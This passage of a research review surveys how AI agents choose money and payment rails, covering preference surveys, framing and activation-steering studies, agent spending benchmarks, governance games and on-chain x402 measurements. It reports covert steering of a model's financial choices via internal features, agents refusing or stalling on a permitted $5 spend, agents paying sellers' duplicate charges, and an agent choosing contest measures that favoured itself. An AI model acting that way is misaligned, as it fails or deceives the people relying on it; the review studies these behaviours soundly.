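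Other labs' models don't fit the claim well either. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 36 models on the ability index the institute used, but it chose stablecoins in 56.7% of answers and Bitcoin in 37.7%. In its notes, the institute described this result as "directly contradicting the idea that smarter models prefer Bitcoin". Among OpenAI's models, Bitcoin's share of answers fell from 37.3% with GPT-4.1 to 18.3% with GPT-5.2. The four highest-scoring models chose Bitcoin in 46% of answers on average, slightly below the survey average.

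Models that reason at length before answering also seem to choose Bitcoin less. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, chose it in 32% of answers, compared with 56% to 60% for the company's other three models. MiniMax's models show a similar gap, but the only one that isn't a reasoning model is built for role-play, which might affect its answers in a survey where models play a part.

In the third quarter of 2026 the institute repeated the survey with 13 newer models from nine labs and published the results as *Store of Value*. Bitcoin's share of the savings answers fell from 79.1% to 70.8%, and ranged from about 40% to 86% across the newer models. Stablecoins' share of the payment answers rose from 53.2% to 73.5%. The biggest change was in the answers about setting prices, where fiat rose from 15.7% to 46.9% and replaced Bitcoin as the most common answer.

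Some of that last change could come from how the answers were sorted. Two cents in USDC is the same price as two cents in dollars, but the sorting rules put the first under stablecoins and the second under fiat. The mix of labs also differed, so the comparison can't show how much any one lab's models changed.

Still, the split between Bitcoin for savings and stablecoins for payments appeared again in a new set of models, which makes it the survey's most reliable result. But the repeat used the same system prompt and questions, although the institute had said in March that future work would test other framings.

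### Eight instruments in eight frames

In *Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models*, Wu (2026) of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance varied the frame, meaning the role or purpose that a prompt gives a model before it chooses. The institute had kept the frame fixed. Wu had nine models rank eight instruments: dollar cash, a bank deposit, a US Treasury bill (short-term government debt), gold, Bitcoin, Ethereum, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 stock index, and residential real estate. Each model ranked the list ten times in each of eight frames, with the instruments in random order.

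| Frame | Bitcoin's mean rank (1 is best, 8 is worst) | Bitcoin in the top three | Bitcoin ahead of the Treasury bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve asset | 6.11 | 2% | 1% |
| Store of value | 5.38 | 25% | 19% |
| Reliable money | 5.01 | 9% | 10% |
| Medium of exchange | 3.57 | 58% | 90% |
| Portfolio diversifier | 3.10 | 66% | 69% |
| Investment return | 3.02 | 77% | 89% |
| Crisis or capital controls | 1.51 | 97% | 97% |
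| Autonomous economic agent | 1.20 | 100% | 100% |

Much of this variation is sensible. A Treasury bill is a safer reserve than Bitcoin, but people can't use it for everyday purchases. When capital controls stop people from moving money abroad, an asset that can cross a border without a bank is appealing.

The "autonomous economic agent" frame, unlike the others, specifies who is choosing rather than a use for money, and it moves Bitcoin from the middle of the list to the top. The institute gave every model in its survey roughly this role. When Wu asked about a store of value outside that role, Bitcoin made the top three in only a quarter of the rankings, while the institute's models chose it in 79% of savings answers. The two studies used different models and different kinds of question, so the role may not explain the whole gap. But Wu used the same models and the same list for each frame,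 and changing the frame from store of value to autonomous agent still moved Bitcoin up by more than four places.

The list explains some of the agent result. A program can hold the key to bitcoin or ether, but it can't keep cash in a drawer, and it would usually need somebody's account or legal name to own the rest. A model choosing for an autonomous agent may be ruling out what the agent can't own. An agent could also hold USDC, but it wasn't on the list. So we can't tell from the 1.20 whether models prefer Bitcoin to stablecoins, which is the comparison that matters most for payments, and one where stablecoins came out ahead in the institute's own survey.

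Even the same frame can produce different results. In the second run of Wu's main test, Claude Opus 4.7 gave Bitcoin an average rank of 2.6 as reliable money, better than any other model did. A separate test of 11 models replaced the stock fund and the real estate with PayPal and Alipay balances, and the same model ranked Bitcoin at 6.6. The two new options could explain at most two places of that four-place drop, so something else about the test must have mattered too.

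In that separate test, all 11 models chose the Treasury bill over Bitcoin whenever Wu offered only those two. Yet three of the models, including Claude Opus 4.7, always ranked Bitcoin first among eight things to hold for ten years. Someone could therefore get almost any answer about Bitcoin from these models by choosing the question.

### The name and the description

Wu also tested whether models respond to Bitcoin's name or to its description in the prompt. The prompts described each instrument with eight yes-or-no attributes, such as legal tender, government backing, fixed supply and decentralization. Wu swapped the descriptions of Bitcoin and the Treasury bill, so that "Bitcoin" had government backing and the Treasury bill was decentralized. In other rounds, Wu replaced the instruments' names with numbers. In another, Wu kept Bitcoin's description but renamed it "Bitstone".

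Removing the names but keeping the original descriptions moved Bitcoin by less than one place for every model. Bitstone ranked about half a place below Bitcoin on average. Swapping the descriptions but keeping the names lowered the Treasury bill by about two places. Wu concludes that models respond mainly to the attributes and little to the name.

The results for individual models support a weaker conclusion, that the name seems to matter little as long as it agrees with the description. When the two conflict, some models appear to rely on what they learned about Bitcoin in training. An instrument with the Treasury bill's description ranked 3.2 on average when it was identified only by a number and 4.5 when it was named Bitcoin. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the ranks were 3.1 and 7.6.

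The three state-backed instruments also share high liquidity and a long history, so the rankings can't show which of these three attributes raised their rank. Wu's descriptions didn't describe Bitcoin as free of counterparty risk, because many people hold it through an exchange. In the institute's study, the models' responses repeatedly cited self-custody as a reason for choosing Bitcoin. A description that assumed self-custody might have raised Bitcoin's rank, even as reliable money.

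If descriptions have this much influence, whoever writes them can affect what an agent chooses. An agent typically learns about its payment tools from short descriptions that a developer wrote. "Pays instantly, with no bank that can block it" and "Pays irreversibly, with no refunds" could both describe the same wallet. Wu didn't test tool descriptions, but their wording probably makes a difference too.

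### Turning Bitcoin up inside a model

Wu also looked inside Gemma 3 27B, which anyone can download, because rankings can't show where in a model a leaning comes from. A sparse autoencoder separates the model's internal activity into patterns called features, some of which correspond to recognizable concepts. Wu searched 16,384 features at one layer for any that respond only to Bitcoin, and one stood out. In a later check, it was active on all 45 prompts about Bitcoin and weakly active on only 3 of 50 others.

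Wu then strengthened or weakened this feature's pattern while the model was choosing. Bitcoin won two of seven comparisons with other assets when the pattern was left unchanged, all seven when it was strengthened, and none when it was weakened. Wu repeated the test with 320 random or scrambled patterns, and none had as strong an effect.

To check whether the feature just makes the word "Bitcoin" more likely to appear, Wu removed the names and had the model choose between two descriptions, one of which matched Bitcoin. Turning up the feature still pushed the model toward the Bitcoin-like description, though the model continued to favor the conventional one.

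The next experiment was closer to a real financial decision. The model divided a budget among nine instruments, this time including USDC, for each of 324 imaginary investors, who differed in traits such as risk tolerance and access to banks. On average, the model put 8.5% of the money in Bitcoin. Turning the feature up raised Bitcoin's share by 5.2 percentage points, and turning the feature down lowered that share by 4.6. Most of the increase was money moved from other crypto holdings, since the total in crypto rose by only 1.3 points.

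When Wu strengthened the feature the most, the model could no longer complete most of a set of unrelated ranking tasks, such as putting planets in order of size. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 has a similar Bitcoin feature, but strengthening it had little more effect than strengthening a random one. Wu also didn't show that the 27B version uses its feature when nobody interferes with it, so the experiment doesn't explain why models rank Bitcoin as they do.

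It does show that somebody with access to a model's internals could alter its financial choices without changing the prompt, and the answers would still read normally. The investor, who sees only the answers, would have no easy way to notice. Wu proposes that know-your-agent checks should also test what an agent prefers and how easily someone can change those preferences. The prompt-based tests would work on any model, but the internal ones require access to the weights, which companies that sell closed models would have to provide.

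### What the answers are evidence of

The institute's press release, *Study* (2026), refers to the models' "revealed preferences". Gilliam correctly objects that the survey measured only stated preferences. No money moved, and the models faced no consequences for their answers, whereas the models tested by Wang and colleagues did. The institute has since acknowledged in an update that its surveys don't measure how agents spend or save actual money. The original study had already listed as a limitation that the preferences "do not predict real-world adoption", which is hard to reconcile with a prediction that agents will demand Bitcoin infrastructure.

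Gilliam's explanation is that the crypto community has filled the training data with its worldview. Training data probably matter, since a model has to learn arguments about censorship resistance somewhere. But AI companies presumably train on much of the same public internet, and their models' average Bitcoin shares ranged from 26% to 68%. The large drop from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 is also hard to explain by what people had written online, which can't have changed that much between the two versions. Some of the difference seems likely to come from choices companies make later in training, when they shape a model's manner and judgment, but the surveys can't separate these causes.

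The effect of framing is much better established. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also found that models' preferences changed with the way options were presented, across a broader range of economic trade-offs where the instructions left the choice open. This could cost a principal money. If an agent would swap bitcoin for USDC, USDC for dollars and dollars for bitcoin, paying a small fee each time, a counterparty could repeat the cycle until the agent's wallet was empty. Economists call this a money pump. None of the surveys of money tested for such a cycle, but an agent whose choice depends on wording has a related weakness, because sellers often write some of the text it reads.

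Gizmodo asked several chatbots about the institute's results. Grok agreed with them. Claude replied that the survey measured "what monetary reasoning emerges when models are framed as economic agents", and that this is different from a preference. Claude's reply describes the survey more accurately than the press release does. Claude models had chosen Bitcoin 68% of the time in the survey, so the reply is also an anecdotal example of how much a model's answer depends on the question.

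Models may still have a disposition toward certain kinds of money, but it depends on the prompt. When a prompt describes a model as an independent economic agent, the model will usually say that it would save in Bitcoin and pay in stablecoins. This could matter in practice if developers write such prompts for agents that control real money. These answers are much weaker evidence about an agent whose prompt says it works for an investor who has funded a card, a prepaid account and a wallet and wants a report by Friday. Neither the institute nor Wu tested that situation. Coding agents that have to add payments to an app often choose Stripe.

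## What agents choose when they have a task to finish

No published study appears to have run the most direct test of which payment rail an agent prefers, which would be to give it money on several rails, send it to a seller that accepts them all, and record which one it uses. Researchers have instead watched agents choose a payment service for somebody else's app, pick products in an online shop, spend real money on a single rail, and choose between sets of rules in a game.

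### Adding payments to an app

Coding agents write software and install the tools it needs. Amplifying, a firm that studies these agents and sells benchmarks to companies that make developer tools, gave Anthropic's Claude Code four small software projects and requests that named no tool, such as "add user authentication". *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) covers 2,430 answers from three Claude models across 20 categories of tool.

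Claude Code chose Stripe in 64 of the 70 payment answers that contained a clear choice (91.4%) and wrote a mock payment page in the other six. Amplifying's *Payments Tools* lists the alternatives Claude Code mentioned as Paddle, LemonSqueezy, PayPal, Square and Braintree, all conventional payment companies. In July, Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeated the test with a newer model, Claude Fable 5, which chose Stripe in all 21 payment answers.

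The firm has a commercial reason to emphasize the importance of these choices, but another company's test had a similar result. Pinggy, a software company, reports on its blog that Armature ran Claude Code, Codex and Cursor on 75 projects, and that the agents chose Stripe in nine in ten payment picks. The three agents agreed on a tool in only 42% of cases overall, so their agreement on Stripe is unusual.

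These tests measure how an app should collect money from its customers, who are mostly people with cards, not how the agent itself would pay two cents for a piece of data. Choosing "Stripe" also doesn't identify a payment rail, since Stripe processes cards and also helped write MPP, which can move stablecoins. Ong and Vikati add that they can't tell whether agents choose a tool because it is better or because it appears more often in the training data.

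The tests could still matter indirectly, because people who build agents also use coding agents. If a developer asks Claude Code to let a shopping agent pay for things, Claude Code's usual choice may determine which payment systems the shopping agent can use. Amplifying didn't test that request, which would have been much more relevant to whether agents prefer payment systems built for machines.

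Agents might also favor payment services connected to the companies that made them, which is worth checking. In Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026), OpenAI's Codex chose Statsig, a testing tool that OpenAI had bought, in 27% of 75 answers, while Claude Code never chose it. Claude Code chose Bun, which Anthropic had bought, in 63% of 30 answers, compared with 13% for Codex. Amplifying notes that this is only a correlation, and differences in training data could produce it without any intent. The comparison had no payments category, but OpenAI and Google have both helped write payment protocols.

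### When only a person can sign up

Fable 5 wrote its own code instead of using a vendor in 21.4% of its picks, up from 11% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. Usually the agent could replace the vendor's tool with a small amount of code, but in one answer it gave another reason. It had to add logins to a web app, and Supabase, which provides databases and login systems, was an obvious candidate. The agent built its own login system because "Supabase needs an account and API keys only you can create". It arranged the code so the developer could switch to Supabase later by replacing one file.

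This is the clearest evidence in the Amplifying studies that an account requirement can change what an agent chooses. The agent could finish the job with its own login system, but with Supabase it would have had to wait for a person. But this is one explanation from one answer, and models' explanations of their choices aren't always accurate. Fable 5 also chose Supabase 15 times elsewhere in the same study. A proper test would give the agent a ready-made Supabase account in half the runs and compare its choices with those in the other half.

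Stripe also requires an account and keys, but Fable 5 chose it every time, probably because an agent can't build its own connection to the banks, whereas it can write a login system in a few minutes. So sign-up requirements seem to matter when the agent has another way to finish the task alone. A funded x402 wallet could give the investor's agent such an alternative if the data company required a new account. The wallet would lose this advantage if the investor had already opened the account and given the agent the key, as in the original example.

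Agents can also have trouble with web pages made for people. Stripe built a benchmark of 11 environments in which agents connect software to its services. Some tasks require the agent to fill in an address and card details at a web checkout. InfoQ (2026) reports that the agent's tools sometimes moved the cursor out of the form, and that agents often gave up when refreshing the page could have fixed it. An agent may therefore avoid such a checkout because of the page rather than the card. If so, a card token that software can send directly would solve the problem.

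### Agents with real money

*AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, a paper written for the joke computer science conference SIGBOVIK, comes closest to testing what agents do when they can spend freely. Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues offered 11 agent setups a prepaid card with $5 of real money on it and told them to spend it on whatever they liked. Seven refused, one stalled, and three chose to donate to charity. One of those three asked the researchers to fill in the donation form.

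Claude's browser extension said that a safety rule prohibited it from entering card numbers, even with permission. MiniMax 2.5 called the offer a credit card scam. Such refusals could bias experiments that compare payment methods. If a researcher types a card number into the prompt but supplies a stablecoin wallet as a software tool, an agent might use the wallet only because its developer trained it not to handle card numbers. A fair test would supply both the card and the wallet as tools. The refusals are also weak evidence about ordinary purchases, because the agents had no task to complete and each setup had only one trial.

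Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gave Claude agents a clearer purpose, which was to negotiate over secondhand goods for 69 employees with budgets of $100 each. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without checking back with the employees. The employees exchanged the goods in person and Anthropic settled the balances with gift cards, so no agent chose how to pay.

Anthropic also ran copies of the market in which some people had a weaker model, without telling them. A stronger model sold a broken folding bike for $65, while the weaker one got $38 for it from the same buyer. Yet people rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair. If people don't notice a difference like that, they probably won't notice if their agent regularly uses a payment system that costs a few cents more, so their satisfaction is poor evidence that the agent pays sensibly.

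The largest of these trials, *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026), had 12 models spend real USDC through x402. In 80 tasks, each model bought data from simulated sellers, kept to a budget and filed an expense report. Some sellers tried to cheat. The researchers compared the payments on the blockchain with the sellers' quotes, the deliveries and the model's report. In another 76 tasks, the models answered financial research questions with data from live sources.

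Of the 960 runs with simulated sellers, 175 failed. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each failed only one of 80 tasks, while GPT-6 Luna passed only 2 of the 26 tasks designed around dishonest sellers. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, agents paid in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of the repeat charges it received, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Agents accepted a price above the seller's listed price in 60 of 343 cases.

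Paying a seller twice can cost less than refusing. In a published example, a seller asked for another tenth of a cent for a company filing. Sonnet paid and failed the task. Opus refused, bought the filing from another seller for one cent, and passed, although its client paid nine-tenths of a cent more than Sonnet's. Refusing may be the better policy if sellers learn from it, but a client who cares only about this purchase would prefer Sonnet's choice.

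BlockRun, which made the benchmark, runs a service that gives agents access to models, so it benefits if agents buy more for themselves. It also ran each model only once on each task. Still, the results suggest that the best rail depends partly on the agent. An investor using Sonnet 5.5 has more reason to want reversible payments than one using GPT-6 Astra. For charges of a tenth of a cent, neither would bother with a dispute, so a simple program that compares each request with past receipts would help more than a different rail.

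On the benchmark's research questions, Claude Fable 5.2 used an average of 0.7 cents' worth of data and cost $2.20 to run. GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper model, used about 1.1 cents' worth of data and cost 1.5 cents to run. Avoiding a 30-cent card fee on a two-cent purchase is clearly worth some thought. But choosing between a card top-up and x402 payments for 500 lookups saves only about 0.02 cents per lookup, and running an expensive model to make that choice could easily cost more than it saves. Developers therefore have a good reason to choose the payment rail in advance rather than leave the choice to the agent.

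### How agents weigh price, refunds and risk

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models in more than 80,000 shopping trials. Its software, ABxLab, sits between a website and the agent and can change a price, a rating or a phrase before the agent sees the page. In each trial, the agent had two similar products open in separate tabs and put one in the cart. The trials used 50 pairs of products and ten persuasive phrases, or nudges, such as "This product is a best seller!" Thirty people also made the same kinds of choices.

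The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being the agent's choice.

| Chooser | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings | Nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | 48.8 | 33.8 | 75.1 | 31.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.2 | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | 1.4 |
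| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | not tested | 9.9 |

Most models chose by rating first, and by price when the ratings were equal. The size of the price difference mattered surprisingly little, since even doubling the price had only a modest effect in a separate test. If agents choose payment rails the same way, a tiny fee difference could move many of an agent's payments from one rail to another.

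Instructions also had a strong effect. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user was on a tight budget, the agents chose mainly on price. Agents that were told the user trusted expert recommendations followed them almost every time. So one sentence from the investor, such as "I want to be able to get my money back", might outweigh any preference the model already has.

One of the nudges, a notice reading "This product cannot be returned—Final sale", made agents less likely to choose a product. The finality of a stablecoin payment is a similar drawback, but the seller has little reason to mention it on the payment page.

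These models are at least a year old, and they chose between only two products at a time. The trials ended once a product was in the cart, so nobody paid for anything. The human comparison group was small, and only the nudges had a statistically significant effect in that group.

A bank's cash manager instead has to choose when to pay. Large banks settle many payments with each other immediately and one at a time, so money a bank sends now isn't available for an urgent payment later. In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 model to act as a cash manager in three imaginary situations.

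In the first, the bank had a $10 balance and two $1 payments waiting, and an urgent $10 payment might arrive in the next period. The model held back both small payments in all ten runs. It did the same in every run when the chance of an urgent payment was only 1%, and in seven of ten runs when the chance was 0.1%. Aldasoro and Desai see this as prudence, but the model could instead be following a fixed rule that hardly depends on the odds. The prompt didn't include the cost of a delay, so neither reading is clearly right.

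The second situation is easier to judge. The bank again had $10, with payments of $1 and $2 waiting, a 90% chance of receiving $2, and a 50% chance of a later urgent payment of $10. In nine of ten runs, the model sent the $1 and held the $2. Sending the $2 instead would have been just as safe, because either way the bank could cover the urgent payment only if the incoming $2 arrived. The model chose cautiously but missed a better option, which Aldasoro and Desai partly acknowledge by calling its choice "not fully optimal".

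In the third situation, the model had to decide how much money to set aside at a cost of 1.5%, given a 99% chance of incoming payments in each of two periods. It set aside $5 in eight of ten runs and more in the others, relying on the incoming money for the rest.

None of this involved choosing a payment rail, but it suggests which features might matter to a model that manages someone's money. Unlike a card, a prepaid account or an MPP session ties up money in advance. An agent with a small budget and uncertain needs might therefore avoid a $20 top-up even if it made each lookup slightly cheaper.

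The role a model is given may also affect what it chooses. The Bitcoin Policy Institute described models as independent economic agents, and some of them treated institutions as a risk to avoid. Aldasoro and Desai gave ChatGPT's agent mode the role of a bank's cash manager and had it complete an online form. One question described several $50 million transfers from a client who normally sent $1 million to $5 million. The agent tended to refer cases like this to a person rather than treat human oversight as an obstacle, although the form made this easy by offering verifying or flagging the payment as possible answers.

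### Choosing between sets of rules

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents choose an institution directly, adapting an experiment that economists had run with people. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose one of two groups to join. Players could keep their tokens or contribute them to their group's pool, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group's members.

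If all seven players were in one group, a player who contributed a token got back only about 0.23 of it, so each did best by contributing nothing while the others contributed. The only difference between the two groups was that members of one could spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each punishment took one token from the punisher and three from the target.

| Player | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution, out of 20 | Punishments per reward |
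|---|---|---|---|
| People, in the earlier experiment | 92.9% in the final rounds | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 70.5% | 12.6 | 0.88 |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 42.9% | 9.3 | 0.22 |
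| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 0.60 |

Three of the four ordinary models almost always joined the group that could enforce cooperation, much as people eventually did. Among the reasoning models, the rate of joining ranged from 28% to 100%. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning often leads models to exploit the group. The low contributions from o1-mini support this, but o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings, contrary to a simple version of that conclusion. Two of the reasoning models played only one game each, and all the models date from early 2025 or before.

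Agents don't uniformly prefer freedom from enforcement. But every model rewarded more often than it punished, while people did the reverse. An agent that joins a system with sanctions may be attracted by the rewards and rarely use its power to punish, like someone who chooses a payment card for its cash back and never disputes a charge.

Rules that work on people may also work badly on agents. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared a similar game with and without punishment. The option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered agents' by 0.25 to 2.32. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that punishment lowered contributions in four of the nine models it could compare. A dispute system that deters dishonest shopkeepers might therefore do less to deter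 a dishonest selling agent, unless the penalty also falls on the person or company behind the agent.

Preventing violations may work better than responding to them afterward. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports that in an experimental market of 18 agents, a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade did better than costly penalties or a court that checked complaints against a public ledger. This supports escrow, but not necessarily on a blockchain, since a marketplace that takes cards can also hold a buyer's money until the goods arrive.

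Agents can also develop their own rules. In *SCARCE* (2026), agents shared coding work over many rounds without being told to track each other's behavior. In one run, Claude Opus 5 relied on reputation in 30% of rounds and GLM-5.2 in 1%, while the smaller models tested did not do so at all. These informal rules can be unfair. *Guardrails Between Agents* mentions an Anthropic experiment in which competing agents agreed to settle a conflict with a performance contest, and the losers stood down. The eventual winner had chosen measures that favored itself. A buyer who relies on ratings devised by selling agents could have the same problem, even if every rating is accurate.

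## What recorded agent payments show

Public ledgers record stablecoin payments, so researchers can measure what agents' wallets spend outside the laboratory. By September 2026, x402 had carried about $53 million in nearly 200 million payments, but researchers can trace very little of that money to purchases by AI agents.

If the investor's agent buys the two-cent figure through x402, the ledger records the two addresses, the amount, the token, the time and the facilitator that submitted the transfer. The ledger doesn't show what the agent bought or whether the data company delivered it, because the request for the figure travels over the ordinary web. A ten-line script that buys the same figure every morning leaves the same kind of record, and so does a data company employee testing the checkout.

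The ledger also can't show whether the agent could have paid another way. The developer has usually already chosen the payment system by giving the agent a stablecoin wallet, as Grigera Naón describes in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (2026).

### How TRM Labs looked for agents

The most direct attempt to separate agents from other software comes from TRM Labs, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) added up every payment that known x402 facilitators had submitted on the Base, Solana and Polygon blockchains since May 2025. Removing addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers cut the total value by about half.

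Under a permissive test, a payer counted as a possible agent if a facilitator submitted its payments, the payments averaged less than a dollar, and the amounts varied. A strict test also required that the pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in the ERC-8004 agent registry or have paid more than one seller.

| Payments counted | Value | Share of all x402 value |
|---|---|---|
| All payments through known facilitators (198.9 million) | $52.7 million | 100% |
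| Left after the three screens | $25.62 million | 49% |
| Apparently by agents, permissive test (7.5% of the screened value) | about $1.9 million | 3.6% |
| Apparently by agents, strict test (0.6% of the screened value) | about $0.15 million | 0.3% |

Hodge presents the two results as bounds, but the true figure could lie outside them. The requirement that amounts vary excludes many payers. It is based on the assumption that an agent tries different services while a script keeps paying the same price, but Hodge acknowledges that many of today's agents may do one job and pay one service repeatedly. The investor's agent would fail both tests if it bought fifty figures at two cents each. An agent that bought $80 shoes would fail because its payments were too large, and a new shop with nine real customers would be screened out.

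These tests can also let through payments they should exclude. A simple script makes varied payments if it calls a service that charges by the amount of text generated, so it can be mistaken for an agent. One operator with ten wallets can pass the ten-buyer screen by paying itself from all of them. Registration in ERC-8004 is weak evidence of being an agent, since anyone can register.

Hodge also reports that agents moved only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026. That range appears to use something close to the strict test, because the strict total of $0.15 million over 16 months averages just under $10,000 a month, while the permissive total averages about $120,000. TRM sells monitoring, and the article ends by calling for "agentic compliance". This commercial interest doesn't explain the low estimate, because TRM would presumably rather report a large agent economy than a tiny one.

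### Money that goes back to the sender

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* examines 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, from mid-September 2025 to late June 2026. It investigates whether the money ever left the payer's control, which is easier to check than whether the payer was an agent. It traces who funded the wallets, groups wallets that share an unusual funder or a distinctive pattern in their addresses, and then follows where the money went.

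| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet paid itself, or the money stayed in a closed group of wallets | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal: payer and recipient belong to one linked group that isn't fully closed | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed: the money reached someone outside any group the researchers identified | 15.0% | 29.1% |

One operator supplied 337 wallets with $40 or $50 each. The wallets then made 31.6 million payments to the operator's own collection address, and 98% of the money that arrived there went back to the original funder. This cost the operator less than $7,000. The payments shouldn't be counted as 31.6 million sales, but they aren't proof of fraud either, because a platform that holds its customers' money could produce a similar pattern while doing real business off the ledger.

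Their estimate of genuine trade ranges from $187,861 to $20.3 million. The lower figure covers payments from payers outside any identified group to services in the catalog that Coinbase runs for x402 sellers. The upper figure includes everything they couldn't show to be fictitious. The lower figure is close to TRM's strict estimate, but probably by coincidence, because it includes purchases by ordinary scripts and excludes anything an agent bought from an unlisted seller. Even the lower figure isn't certain, because a payer and a seller can be connected in ways that don't appear on the ledger.

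The catalog advertised 25,163 paid resources on Base in June, but these led to only 811 different recipients, and only 249 of those recipients had ever earned at least $10. Of the 910 websites behind the listings, 474 returned a price when sent a request. An agent would currently struggle to find enough established sellers there to make the hundreds of one-time purchases that favor stablecoins most.

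Customers of advertised services also tended to pay at certain times of day, while wallets in the fictitious and internal groups mostly paid around the clock. On the paper's measure, where zero means constant activity, the typical scores were 0.79 for customers of advertised services, 0.12 for internal groups and 0.08 for fictitious ones. A plausible explanation is that people start the jobs that lead to real purchases, mostly during their own working day. If so, these agents are more like the investor's research assistant than like independent businesses.

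### The token rush of late 2025

x402's first surge had little to do with agents buying services. In late October 2025, a token called PING went on sale through the protocol, and buyers paid to have new tokens created for them, a process known as minting. Daily x402 payments on Base jumped by about 1.5 million. Dune, a blockchain data company, reported at the time that volume had passed $800,000 a day at its peak, and described the surge as coming "amid rapid adoption by tech giants". The tech companies were real supporters of x402, but *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* attributes the jump to the token launch. Hodge likewise found that speculation, much of it apparently the minting of meme tokens, dominated the identifiable purchases in late 2025, alongside a burst of payments to one AI analysis service.

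An even larger jump came in mid-November, when three wallets sent 27 million payments to themselves in two weeks, then all stopped within the same two seconds. November's total reached 64 million payments, nearly half of everything the researchers counted on Base in nine months. Meanwhile, the number of paying addresses fell from 175,234 in October to 118,764 in November and 14,581 in January. Any running total of x402 payments that a company quotes today still includes those two weeks unless the company has removed them.

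The value of payments fell as the rush ended. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports, using figures from the data company Artemis, that monthly value fell 77%, from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026. Hodge found that a single payment contract dominated purchases in the first half of the year, and that AI services returned in mid-2026 through a router that passes agents' payments on to sellers.

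The number of payments has since risen sharply. Base processed an average of about 145,500 x402 payments a day in the first half of 2026. Jin and colleagues counted 11.6 million in the 30 days before August 3, or 388,000 a day, with an average value of 5.5 cents. In the week of August 17, according to Cryptopolitan, x402 carried 8.7 million transfers, its highest weekly count of the year, worth $367,950 in total.

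Eric Jardine, head of research at the blockchain analytics company Chainalysis, told Grigera Naón that he expects the growth to be exponential, because each new user makes the network more attractive to others. The payment counts could fit that forecast, but they are the easiest numbers to inflate, and the jump in June came from one payer and one recipient. Hodge's estimate of active agents rose in the spring, peaked in the middle of the year and then fell, whereas under Jardine's theory it should have kept rising.

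### Why the published totals differ

Most of the disagreement comes from deciding which transfers belong to x402, since nothing on the ledger carries that label. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* applied five rules to the same nine months on the same blockchain:

| Transfers counted | Total value |
|---|---|
| Every USDC transfer sent by any address that ever submits payments of this kind | $42.3 billion |
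| Every USDC transfer that uses the kind of signed authorization x402 uses | $772 million |
| Only those submitted by known x402 facilitators | $44.1 million |
| Only those that reached a service in the catalog | $13.3 million |
| Only those that also came from a payer outside any identified group | $187,861 |

A loose rule for counting agent payments mostly adds large transfers that people and companies make for other reasons. Bitquery totaled every signed USDC authorization on five blockchains in August 2026 and got $2.59 billion. Arbitrum had 90% of the money but only 1.9% of the payments. Bitquery warns that transfers to exchanges look the same in the data as purchases by agents, and suggests separating them by size and destination.

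Keyrock, a cryptocurrency trading firm, published one of the highest totals for agents specifically, $73 million over 176 million payments (Harvey, *Who Pays the Agent?*). OpenZeppelin (2026) dates that count to the year ending in April 2026. The total is $20 million more than TRM found over a longer period, so Keyrock probably included transfers that TRM left out. Keyrock wrote the report with Coinbase, Tempo and Virtuals, which all benefit if agents pay on blockchains. Yet Harvey concedes that the machine economy "just isn't doing commerce yet".

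Visa paid for a joint study with Artemis that removed the self-dealing and test payments they could identify. This left 109.6 million x402 payments totaling $15.0 million by April 21, 2026. MPP, which had launched a few weeks earlier, had carried about $25,000. Visa describes the average payment on both protocols as a fraction of a cent, but its totals give an average of 14 cents for x402 and 22 cents for MPP. Visa may have meant the typical payment, with a few large ones raising the average.

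Even adjusted figures from the same data company don't agree. In the Artemis series that CryptoSlate cites, the busiest month had 4.85 million transactions. Twelve such months would give 58 million, about half of Visa's total. The label "adjusted" is therefore of little use to readers unless the publisher explains the adjustment.

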